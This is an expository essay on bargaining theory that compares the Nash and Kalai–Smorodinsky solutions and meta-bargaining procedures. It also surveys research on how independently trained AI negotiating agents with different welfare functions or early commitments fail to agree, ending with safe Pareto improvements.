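An even split of 100 units doesn't tell us which solution the game favours, since most rules recommend it. The tariff negotiation is more informative. Suppose again that the candidate country is risk-averse, with a payoff of √*t* from a tariff *t*, while the European Union's payoff is 1 − *t*. Let *u* be the tariff that the Union proposes on its turns and *c* the tariff that the candidate proposes. Each side offers the other just enough to prevent a rejection:

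√*u* = δ√*c* and 1 − *c* = δ(1 − *u*)

Solving these gives *c* = 1/(1 + δ + δ²) and *u* = δ²*c*. If δ is 0.9, the candidate proposes a tariff of 0.369 and the Union proposes 0.299. As δ approaches 1, both proposals approach the Nash tariff of 1/3, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff is about 0.38.

The two equations also show why the limit is Nash's solution. They imply that √*u*(1 − *u*) = √*c*(1 − *c*), so both proposals give the same product of payoffs. The proposals lie on either side of the tariff with the highest product, and both approach it as δ rises. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved the general result for impatient players and for players who face a risk of breakdown.

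In the capped split, party 2 would propose 50–50 on its turn, since it cannot use more than 50. If δ is 0.9, party 1 therefore has to offer it 45 and keeps 55, and if δ is 0.99, party 1 keeps 50.5. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50, which Nash's rule recommends.

This supports the Nash solution, but only if the parties are equally patient. Suppose each round of delay reduces party 1's payoff by one percent and party 2's by two percent, so δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.98. If party 1 proposes first, it keeps 100(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), or about 67.1 units. As the rounds become shorter while party 2 remains twice as impatient, party 1's share approaches two thirds. This limit is the weighted Nash solution that matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

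The result also depends on how the talks can end. In the problem without the cap, suppose party 1 can get 20 units elsewhere. If it gets them only when the talks collapse by accident, they are its disagreement payoff, and the Nash solution is 60–40. If party 1 can instead walk away whenever it likes, the division stays close to 50–50, because leaving would mean giving up about 50 units for 20 and party 2 has no reason to believe a threat to do so. Two analysts who both accept Rubinstein's model can therefore disagree by 10 units about party 1's share.

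### Procedures that lead elsewhere

An older argument for Nash's solution doesn't need alternating offers. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) traces it to Frederik Zeuthen and later John Harsanyi, who studied a series of mutual concessions. Zeuthen assumed that the next concession comes from the party that would accept less risk of breakdown to avoid giving in. Suppose party 1 proposes 66.7–33.3 in the capped split and party 2 proposes 50–50. Party 1 gets 50 if it gives in and 66.7 if it holds out successfully, so it would accept a risk of up to 25 percent. Party 2 gets 33.3 if it gives in and 50 if it holds out successfully, so it would accept up to 33.3 percent. Party 1 therefore concedes next. In general, the party whose proposal has the smaller product of payoffs makes the next concession, so the concessions lead to the Nash solution.

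The weak premise is that the party less tolerant of risk concedes. Even if party 1 knows that party 2 can bear more risk, it may hold out because it expects party 2 to give way. As in the game of Chicken, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and comparing their tolerances for risk doesn't settle what they should expect.

Other procedures lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs mentions one by Moulin (1984), in which each party bids a probability and the higher bidder makes an offer. If the other party rejects it, then with the probability named in the winning bid, that party can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

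In the capped split, making the final offer is worth 100 to party 1 and 50 to party 2. If party 1 wins with a bid of 60 percent, it must offer party 2 60 percent of 50, which is 30, and it keeps 70. If party 2 wins with the same bid, it must offer party 1 60, and it keeps 40. Each party would rather win than lose (70 against 60 for party 1, and 40 against 30 for party 2), so each has a reason to bid more. At 75 percent, both would rather lose. At two thirds, they are indifferent, because party 1 gets 66.7 and party 2 gets 33.3 whoever wins.

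Moulin's lottery gives a party that rejects an offer a real chance of its best possible payoff, so that payoff affects what the other side has to offer. Under alternating offers, neither party ever has a credible chance of getting its best possible payoff. Choosing between the two games therefore has much the same effect as choosing between the two axioms.

*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* finds that neither solution is stable when parties can dispute the assignment of an item by appealing to a third party who decides at random. The paper also derives a stable allocation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems always to dominate this allocation, which the paper counts in that solution's favour. This argument will carry little weight with anyone who doubts that real arbitrators decide at random.

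*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) quotes a passage in which Nash accepted that a theorist has to restrict the negotiation process in order to model it. If a contract already requires two firms to take turns making offers, they can use Rubinstein's result to predict roughly what they will agree to. But two parties with no agreed procedure would first have to choose one, and in the capped split party 1 would prefer Moulin's game while party 2 would prefer alternating offers with equal patience.

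### Bargaining over the rule

Eric van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) makes the choice of a solution part of the game. Each party names a bargaining solution, and a procedure applies both. If the two solutions conflict, the procedure caps each party's payoff at the amount its own solution gave it, then applies both solutions to the smaller problem. It repeats these steps as long as the solutions conflict.

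Suppose that party 1 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the capped split and party 2 names Nash's. Party 1 first claims 66.7 and party 2 claims 50. Party 1 can then get at most 66.7, so the ideal point moves from (100, 50) to (66.7, 50). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives party 1 only 57.1, which becomes its next cap.

| Round | Party 1's claim (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Party 2's claim (Nash) | Total |
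|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 50 | 116.7 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 50 | 107.1 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 50 | 103.3 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 50 | 101.6 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 50 | 100.8 |

If party 1 claims *x* in one round, it claims 100*x*/(*x* + 50) in the next, so its claims tend to 50. Party 1 would have done equally well by naming Nash's solution at the start. If both parties named the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they would agree on 66.7–33.3 immediately, but party 2 could gain 16.7 units by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem.

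Van Damme's argument lets an opponent of Nash's solution use any admissible solution and still arrives at Nash's. But it admits only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, invariant to rescaling and risk-sensitive. Risk sensitivity means that a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. These conditions exclude the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which are not invariant to rescaling. Parties who think they can compare their gains directly therefore cannot propose their preferred rule, so the argument may not persuade them.

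The capping step is more controversial. Party 2's claim stays at 50 because Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while party 1's claim falls because each cap lowers party 1's ideal payoff. A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky could reply that the original ideal point is the relevant one, and that party 1 should not lose part of its entitlement just because it asked for less than everything.

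Van Damme found that a much weaker axiom about repeated application could replace independence in a derivation of Nash's solution. But other ways of weakening independence lead to different solutions. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) combines one such weakening with standard axioms, for problems that need not be convex, and obtains a family of solutions that bridge Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Like the weighted Nash rules, these solutions maximise weighted products, but their weights depend on the problem.

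Later work modified van Damme's procedure, and some of the changes led it to select a different solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, pointed out that the original procedure can produce an inefficient outcome. For example, if party 1 names Nash's solution in the capped split and party 2 names Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they claim only 50 and 33.3 units, and 16.7 are wasted. Naeve-Steinweg's repaired version preserves van Damme's conclusion. But Youngsub Chun had modified the procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs Chun's version with the same result. Another variant, in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, selects the egalitarian solution.

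The game theorist Walter Trockel has results on both sides of this question. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) supports Nash's solution with a game in which any number of players can name any bargaining solution, so the objection to van Damme's restricted list does not apply. Trockel's *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* gives a method for constructing games whose only equilibrium matches a chosen solution, and the method also works for Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution.

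The parties can also build on what they already accept. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose a procedure that improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches an efficient agreement. Suppose each stage guarantees each party the smaller of the two amounts that the competing solutions give it. In the capped split, party 1 is then guaranteed 50 and party 2 33.3. Both solutions divide the remaining 16.7 units equally, so the parties agree on 58.3–41.7 after one step. Party 1 gets 8.3 units less under van Damme's procedure with the same opening claims.

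So the parties need to agree on a procedure for choosing a solution, and their interests conflict over the procedure just as they do over the solution. They could use a further procedure to choose between procedures, but then they would need to agree on that one. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) defend their own procedure, Unanimous-Concession, by analysing its axioms, which brings back the kind of dispute that the procedure was meant to settle. Van Damme's result is useful to parties who already accept his rules, and perhaps to an outsider who wants a reason to recommend the Nash solution, but it gives party 1 little reason to accept those rules.

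Parties who agree on Nash's solution must still agree on which payoffs to use in it. In the tariff negotiation, the risk-averse candidate gets a tariff of 1/3 if it reports its payoff honestly, but can get 1/2 by claiming to be risk-neutral. Kıbrıs reports a result of Crawford and Varian (1979) that under Nash's solution, each party does best to appear as little risk-averse as possible, whatever the other does. When the parties divide a single good, this leads to equal division.

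### A theorem about consistent selection

So far, the candidates have been rules for bargaining problems. A more ambitious theory would select equilibria in games of every kind, and a theorem by Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, limits what such a theory can do. It concerns rules that assign to each game a set of acceptable strategy combinations, and it uses three conditions:

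- **One-person rationality.** In a game with one player, the rule accepts exactly the strategies that give that player its highest payoff.
- **Consistency.** If the rule accepts a combination in a large game, and we fix what some of the players do, then the rule also accepts what the remaining players do in the smaller game that is left.
- **Non-emptiness.** The rule accepts at least one combination in every game. A restricted version asks this only of games that have an equilibrium.

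The theorem covers finite games with mixed strategies. It also covers games with compact, convex strategy sets and continuous, concave payoffs. In both classes, only the rule that accepts every Nash equilibrium satisfies all three conditions, so a rule that discards even one equilibrium of one game must violate at least one condition.

Such a rule accepts only Nash equilibria. If we fix every player's strategy except one in a combination the rule accepts, then by consistency the rule also accepts the remaining player's strategy in the resulting one-player game. That strategy must therefore be the player's best reply to the others. The same holds for every player, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium.

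Surprisingly, the rule must accept all of them. Suppose someone wants to accept only the Stravinsky concert in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. We can add a third player, a sponsor who wants both friends to go to the Bach concert. If the sponsor stays out, the friends' payoffs do not change, and the sponsor gets 1 if both choose Bach and 0 otherwise. If the sponsor pays, each friend who chooses Bach receives an extra 4, and the sponsor gets 1/2 whatever they choose.

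In the only equilibrium of this larger game, the sponsor stays out and both friends choose Bach. If the friends expected the sponsor to pay, each would choose Bach whatever the other did, and the sponsor would then do better by staying out. If the sponsor stayed out and the friends played either of their other two equilibria, they would both choose Bach at most 24 percent of the time, and the sponsor would do better by paying. The sponsor also can't randomise in equilibrium. It would do so only if the probability that both friends chose Bach were exactly 1/2, and no equilibrium between the friends gives that probability, whatever the chance of a payment.

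Non-emptiness requires the rule to accept something in the larger game, and the rule accepts only equilibria, so it must accept this one. If the sponsor's decision to stay out is held fixed, the friends are left with ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, and consistency requires the rule to accept the Bach concert there too. The same argument with a sponsor who prefers Stravinsky shows that the rule must also accept the Stravinsky concert. The theorem extends this result to every equilibrium of every game in the two classes, including the mixed equilibrium of Chicken.

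*The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form* (Peleg and Tijs, 1992) had earlier characterised Nash equilibrium by one-person rationality, consistency and a converse of consistency, which says that a combination acceptable in all the smaller games is also acceptable in the large one. A critic could say that this converse condition nearly requires a rule to accept every equilibrium. Norde and colleagues need only the much weaker condition that the rule always gives some answer.

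*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) cites the theorem when calling equilibrium selection "arguably unsolvable". The qualifier is appropriate because one can reject consistency. Friends who know that a sponsor is ready to pay for Bach have a reason to expect each other at the Bach concert that they would lack without the sponsor, even though the sponsor ends up paying nothing. A theory that uses such background information could treat the two situations differently. Harsanyi and Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection picks a single equilibrium in every finite game, so it must violate one of the conditions.

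The theorem weakens the hope that sufficiently rational agents would all derive the same choice from general principles. One attractive set of principles doesn't rule out any equilibrium, and agents who give up one of those principles can do so in many ways. Two agents may still coordinate in a particular negotiation if they have a shared history or an obvious focal point.

### What people do

People may share a standard that the theory doesn't supply. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1975) tested Nash's axioms by having pairs of people negotiate face to face over small sums, with ten pairs in each of three versions. In the first version, all ten pairs split a dollar equally.

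In the second version, one person could receive at most 60 cents. Nash's solution is still 50–50, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives the other person 62.5 cents. All ten pairs chose the 50–50 split that independence requires, which violates monotonicity.

The third version weakens the case for the Nash solution. The pairs divided 60 chips, each worth 2 cents to one person and 1 cent to the other. Both solutions are invariant to rescaling, so the value of a chip should not matter and each person should get 30 chips, worth 60 cents to the first and 30 cents to the second. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so each received 40 cents. The egalitarian rule, applied to money, predicts the results of all three versions, which neither of the two leading solutions does.

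Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*, found that agreements depend on what the players know about each other's prizes. Their subjects divided lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their probability of winning a personal prize. That probability is a suitable measure of payoff whatever a player's attitude to risk. When either player can receive all the tickets, both leading solutions recommend an equal split. Subjects who knew only their own prizes agreed on splits close to equal. When both knew that one prize was \$1.25 and the other \$3.75, agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. A 75–25 split would have equalised their expected winnings at about 94 cents.

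Knowing the other person's prize changes neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point in this design, so no rule that depends only on those two things can explain the shift. The subjects seem to have used equal money as a standard when they knew both prizes and equal tickets otherwise. Such a standard works for two people dividing cash, but two countries that exchange oil revenue for border security have no common unit and may disagree about what counts as an equal gain.

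More recent evidence also points away from Nash's solution. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the experiment compared Nash's rule with Kalai's proportional rule, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. Buyers and sellers negotiated over how much of a good to produce and how much to pay for it. When buyers had enough money, the agreements implied equal bargaining power, which makes the proportional rule the same as the egalitarian one. When the experimenters limited the buyers' money, which made the two rules' predictions differ, the agreements fitted the proportional rule better than Nash's.

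## How agents committed to different solutions fail to agree

In the bargaining experiments, pairs usually reached agreement because both people used the same standard, such as equal money. Agents that have settled on different standards may not agree at all. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases where agents follow different rules for choosing among efficient outcomes and each rule is defensible on its own. The companies in their example might train their negotiating systems to maximise different welfare functions, which score an outcome by how good it is for both parties together. The systems may then be unable to reach a deal, even if both companies were trying to be fair.

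Stastny and colleagues treat efficiency and impartiality (the symmetry axiom) as uncontroversial, so a formula that counts only party 1's payoff is not a defensible rule.

### Other reasons why talks fail

Normative disagreement differs from defection, though the two are easily confused. The suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree on which outcome counts as cooperating, but each gains by departing from it. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, neither friend can gain by going to a different concert from the other, since both then get nothing. Neither is trying to cheat, so a threat to punish cheating does not help them.

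This kind of disagreement also differs from conflict caused by ignorance of the payoffs. Two states may fight because each overestimates its own army or suspects the other of bluffing, and better information could then prevent the war. In the capped split, both parties know the cap, the payoffs and each other's axioms, but they can still disagree. In pure miscoordination, the parties don't care which outcome they coordinate on, so one message is enough. When they prefer different outcomes, party 1 has a reason to refuse a proposal such as "let's split it evenly".

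*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise lists different notions of fairness and incompatible commitments separately from false beliefs about the other side's capabilities and intentions. Real disputes can have several of these causes. Stastny and colleagues point out that norms can also concern what a reasonable agent should believe when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, two countries might both accept Nash's rule but use different disagreement points because they start from different assumptions about who would win a war.

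### When two demands are incompatible

Suppose each party demands the share that its own rule recommends for it. The talks fail exactly when the pair of demands lies outside the feasible set. In the capped split, party 1 uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands 66.7, while party 2 uses the Nash solution and demands 50. The demands add up to 116.7, so both parties get 0.

If the parties swap rules, party 1 asks for 50 and party 2 asks for 33.3. Both get what they asked for, but 16.7 units go unclaimed.

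The same thing happens with any two rules that pick different efficient agreements. Call the agreements *a* and *b*, and suppose party 1 gets more from *a*. Party 2 must then get more from *b*, because otherwise *a* would be a Pareto improvement on *b*. If each party demands its share of the agreement it prefers, they demand (*a*₁, *b*₂). This pair gives party 2 as much as *b* does and party 1 more, so *b* would not be efficient if the pair were feasible. The demands are therefore incompatible. If each party instead demands its share of the agreement the other prefers, both ask for the smaller of their two amounts, which wastes part of the gain.

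The size of the loss depends little on how far apart the two solutions are. If party 2 can use only 20 units, the solutions differ by just 3.3 units, but parties that demand 83.3 and 20 still lose all 100. If Nalebuff is right that each side tends to pick the perspective that favours it, demands will exceed the total more often than they fall short of it.

This assumes that the parties cannot revise their demands once these prove incompatible. Two people negotiating in person usually can. The assumption fits better when there is a hard deadline, or when the representatives are systems whose principals fixed their behaviour in advance.

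### When insisting is rational

A party that knows about the dispute could avoid a collision by accepting the other's rule. Whether it should depends on what it expects the other to do. If each party in the capped split can either insist on its own rule or give way and ask for what it would get under the other's rule, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Party 2 insists (asks for 50) | Party 2 gives way (asks for 33.3) |
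|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 insists (asks for 66.7)** | 0, 0 | 66.7, 33.3 |
| **Party 1 gives way (asks for 50)** | 50, 50 | 50, 33.3 |

Suppose party 2 thinks that party 1 will insist with probability *p*. Insisting then gives party 2 an average of 50(1 − *p*), while giving way gives it 33.3 whatever party 1 does, so party 2 does better by insisting if *p* is below 1/3. If party 1 thinks that party 2 will insist with probability *q*, insisting gives party 1 an average of 66.7(1 − *q*), while giving way gives it 50 whatever party 2 does, so party 1 does better by insisting if *q* is below 1/4. These thresholds are the same fractions as in Zeuthen's theory of concessions.

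Both conditions can hold at once. If each party thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will insist, party 1 expects 53.3 from insisting and party 2 expects 40. These expectations add up to less than 100, so the parties are not obviously overconfident. They both insist and get 0.

The estimates in this example are wrong, since each party was certain to insist. But the parties can't work out from the payoffs which estimates are right. The game has the same structure as Chicken, with one equilibrium in which party 1 gets its way and another in which party 2 does. In a third, mixed equilibrium, party 1 insists with probability 1/3 and party 2 with probability 1/4. Both insist one time in twelve, and on average they get 50 and 33.3, which is what each could have secured by giving way.

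### Learning agents with different welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues appear to have been the first to demonstrate this failure in learning agents that had not trained together. Earlier researchers had studied negotiation between learning agents, but not between independently trained ones.

The simplest bargaining environment repeats the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. The researchers also built a bargaining game on a grid, where a red and a blue player collect coins. The players can take a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if the players always take the cooperation coins, but under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, it is better if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a disagreement coin. For comparison,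 the researchers used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an older coin game, which each have a single obvious way to cooperate.

They trained agents with two kinds of algorithm. The first is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects. The agent learns two policies, each specifying what to do after any sequence of observations. The cooperative policy maximises a given welfare function. The punishment policy minimises the other player's reward, and the agent switches to it when it detects defection. The researchers gave some of these agents a utilitarian welfare function and others an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total reward. The second algorithm, LOLA, takes no explicit welfare function. A LOLA agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns.

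After training, the researchers paired each agent either with its training partner (self-play) or with an agent from a separate training run (cross-play). They needed a measure of success that did not take sides between welfare functions. For each function *w* in use, they calculated how far the agents had got from disagreement towards the best possible value:

(*w*(result) − *w*(disagreement)) / (*w*(best) − *w*(disagreement))

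The normalised score is the highest of these numbers. For example, always meeting at the Stravinsky concert achieves 80 percent of the maximum total payoff (4 instead of 5), but it scores 1 if it is the best outcome under the inequity-averse function. A low score therefore means the agents did badly by every standard in use.

In the two comparison games, agents typically continued to cooperate when paired with unfamiliar agents. In the two bargaining games, scores dropped slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. The scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the grid bargaining game show how large the drop can be. The last row and column are for agents that can use either welfare function.

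| One player's welfare function | Other player: utilitarian | Other player: inequity-averse | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different welfare functions scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function. The capped split suggests why. If the advantaged player is utilitarian and the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse, each follows the rule that favours it, so their behaviour is incompatible. If the functions are swapped, the disadvantaged player doesn't take the extra coins that the other would have allowed.

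In the grid game, the tit-for-tat agents also mistook normative disagreement for defection. They punished some of their opponents' moves even though those moves served an impartial welfare function. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat the other player's different choice as defection, but they had no other way to respond to it.

It is less clear how far these results apply to other agents. The researchers deliberately gave the tit-for-tat agents different welfare functions, and discarded runs of Bach or Stravinsky in which an agent with the utilitarian function learned the equal outcome instead. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents have different welfare functions, but provides little evidence about how often developers would end up with different ones. The LOLA results bear more directly on that question. In Bach or Stravinsky, separate runs of LOLA settled on different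 efficient outcomes even though nobody had specified a welfare function, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. In the grid bargaining game, though, nearly all the LOLA agents learned similar, egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian" for the comparison and found little extra failure when agents from the two groups played each other.

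The same structure appears in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a later benchmark that measures language models' cooperation in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. On one simplified board, two players border the same neutral province. Every player can occupy a neutral province on the first turn and then disband its armies, but one of these two has to leave the shared province to the other. *Welfare Diplomacy* proves that both ways of allocating the province are efficient equilibria, and each of the two players prefers the one in which it gets the province. Researchers can use the benchmark to test equilibrium selection in much more capable agents, but the theorem doesn't show how often such agents would fail to agree.

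### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues call the "either" agents in the table norm-adaptive, meaning that they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent starts with one welfare function from a set. If it sees that the other player is following a different function from the set, it draws again and may switch. It punishes the other player only if no function in the set explains their behaviour. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two players' sets had no function in common.

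Often only one side needs to be flexible. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the inequity-averse player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the utilitarian player flexible raised it to 0.91. Flexibility can also lower the score slightly. A strict utilitarian scored 0.82 with another strict utilitarian but 0.69 with a flexible partner, perhaps because the flexible agent spends some time on the wrong function.

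Flexible agents can also be exploited, which is a more serious problem. An agent that accepts either function will follow the inequity-averse one if its opponent accepts only that one. In the capped split, a flexible party 2 gets 33.3 when it meets a strict party 1, which accepts only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, while a strict party 2 gets 50 when it meets a flexible party 1. Suppose that two flexible parties settle on each rule half the time, so that party 1 averages 58.3 and party 2 averages 41.7. Party 2 then does better by being strict if it thinks the chance that party 1 is strict is below 1/5, and party 1 does better by being strict if it thinks the chance that party 2 is strict is below 1/7. These thresholds are lower than the earlier 1/3 and 1/4 because flexibility now yields more when the other side is also flexible. But if both parties' estimates are below these thresholds,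 both will still choose to be strict and get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff extends beyond their algorithm. Suppose that two followers of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are in equilibrium with each other, and that two followers of Nash's rule are as well. If party 1 from the first pair meets party 2 from the second, party 1 can get at most 50. If it could get more, party 1 in the Nash pair would gain by switching to the same strategy, and the Nash pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, party 2 can get at most 33.3.

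Party 1 could try to do better against Nash's followers by conceding the full 50 they ask for. But accommodating a rival rule gives partners a reason to adopt it. A partner who would otherwise have accepted 33.3 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could get 50 by claiming to follow Nash.

Two strict agents can end up far below these limits. For certain repeated games, Stastny and colleagues prove that each rule has a policy that is optimal when both players follow that rule but disastrous when they follow different rules. A player using such a policy cooperates until the other departs from the expected pattern, then permanently takes the action that hurts the other most. When the players follow different rules, each eventually treats the other's behaviour as a violation, and they punish each other from then on.

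### Commitments made before the other side's are visible

An agent may also commit to a demand on purpose, because a visible commitment can force the other side to give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Because each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in 60 percent before either sees what the other has done.

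Each AI has a reason to take this risk. If one is visibly committed to 60, the other can only choose between 40 and nothing. An AI that expects to get 40 if it waits does better by committing to 60, as long as it believes the chance that the other is also committing to 60 is below 1/3.

Making commitments conditional may not solve the problem. An AI could commit to demanding 60 unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment, but the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an AI might expect others to exploit this exception by making high demands, and so prefer to commit unconditionally.

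DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who bargain through programs. Each program can base its demand on the other program instead of making a fixed demand. If Bob looks at Alice's program before he chooses his own, he can avoid making an incompatible demand. But Alice's program may demand more from anyone who looked, since someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Even if she cannot write such a program, she could watch for Bob to look and then lock in a high demand. Bob therefore has to choose between accepting a safe but worse deal and committing without looking, which might get him a better deal but risks incompatible demands.

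Bob could instead choose blindly but have his program lower its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. However, Alice's program can demand more from programs with this feature, so Bob may leave it out if he is willing to accept some risk.

If Alice and Bob reason in nearly the same way, each might treat its own choice as strong evidence of the other's, and both might then choose a fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this is guaranteed, because two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice but model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different computational shortcuts. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton make a similar point about arbitrarily capable agents, which may still start from different prior beliefs or handle limited computing time differently.

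DiGiovanni argues that even intelligent agents may fail to predict each other, because past behaviour is a poor guide to a new and much more important negotiation. Some theorems do show that players who learn from repeated play approach an equilibrium. But Bob's earlier choices depended on what he then believed about other agents, and he has presumably changed those beliefs since. Alice has to guess from those choices how he will act when the stakes are higher and perhaps no authority can enforce agreements. It seems right that the evidence can support several reasonable forecasts, though agents with a long shared history would have less room to disagree. DiGiovanni concludes that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, but also that conflict is not inevitable and risking it is not always rational.

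### Rejecting unfair demands at random

On a more optimistic view, a party can make unfair demands unprofitable without refusing them outright. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2013 that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the proposal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

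In the capped split, party 2 considers 50–50 fair, so it would accept less than 50 as long as party 1 also gets less than 50. Party 1 would accept less than 66.7 as long as party 2 gets less than 33.3. They can settle with party 1 getting just under 50 and party 2 just under 33.3. This wastes about 16.7 units but is much better than losing all 100, and neither party gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness.

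In a later version of the idea, you accept an unfair offer only with some probability. Suppose someone divides \$10 and offers you \$4, when you consider \$5 fair. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person keeps \$6 if you accept, so their average payoff is slightly below \$5, and they would have done better to offer \$5. If they offer only \$1, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. In general, you accept with a probability just below the other side's fair payoff divided by the payoff it demands.

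If party 1 demands 66.7 in the capped split, party 2 accepts with a probability just below 50/66.7, or 75 percent. If party 2 demands 50 and party 1 considers 33.3 fair, party 1 accepts with a probability just below two thirds. Party 2 therefore rejects with a probability just above 1/4 and party 1 with a probability just above 1/3, which is just enough to make insisting on either demand not worthwhile.

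This policy also limits the damage when the parties sincerely disagree. If party 1 demands 66.7 anyway, it gets just under 50 on average and party 2 gets just under 25. That is worse for party 2 than accepting 33.3 every time, but better than the 0 it would get if both parties held rigidly to their demands. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 5 and 1 when one player swerves, suppose both players regard 3 each as fair. Against a committed opponent, a player following the policy would swerve with a probability just below 6/7, which keeps the opponent's average payoff just below 3. The two would then collide slightly more than one time in seven.

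The calculation depends on knowing the other side's payoffs, and each party still uses its own idea of what is fair. But the main difficulty is that party 2's policy deters party 1 only if party 1 expected it when choosing its demand. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) distinguishes a choice that turns out well from a choice that was best given what the agent believed beforehand. Party 1 may have committed to 66.7 because it expected party 2 to give way. When party 2 then rejects the demand, party 1 may regret its commitment, but by then it is too late to prevent the conflict.

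Supporters of the policy can reply that party 2 should apply it even to a fixed demand, because an agent that accepts fixed demands encourages others to fix theirs. This is a good reason for party 2 to keep its policy, but party 1 can reason in much the same way. If many agents accept fixed demands, party 1 has a reason to fix its own without regard to party 2's policy. Each party would like the other to adapt. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one.

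The calibrated version is also easy to undermine, because it makes an unfair demand only slightly worse for party 1 than a fair one. Suppose party 2 would accept the demand for 66.7 with a probability of 74 percent. Party 1 still does better by making the demand if it thinks there is more than about a 4 percent chance that it is facing someone who always accepts. If party 2 accepted only half the time, party 1 would need to put that chance above 50 percent. Rejecting more often is a much stronger deterrent, but if party 1 makes the demand anyway, party 2 gets 16.7 on average instead of 24.7.

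## What a safe Pareto improvement is

The proposals in the last section try to stop the parties from making incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) keeps the demands the same but changes the representatives' instructions so that incompatible demands do less harm and no principal can end up worse off than under the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, in conflict over the desert.

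### The Demand Game and its replacement

In the full version of this conflict, the Demand Game, a country can also choose not to raise an army. Each commission has four options:

- DM (demand with military): invade the desert.
- RM (refrain with military): leave the desert to the other country but build defences at home.
- DL (demand with leader): claim the desert by sending only the country's leader.
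- RL (refrain with leader): make no claim and raise no army.

Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

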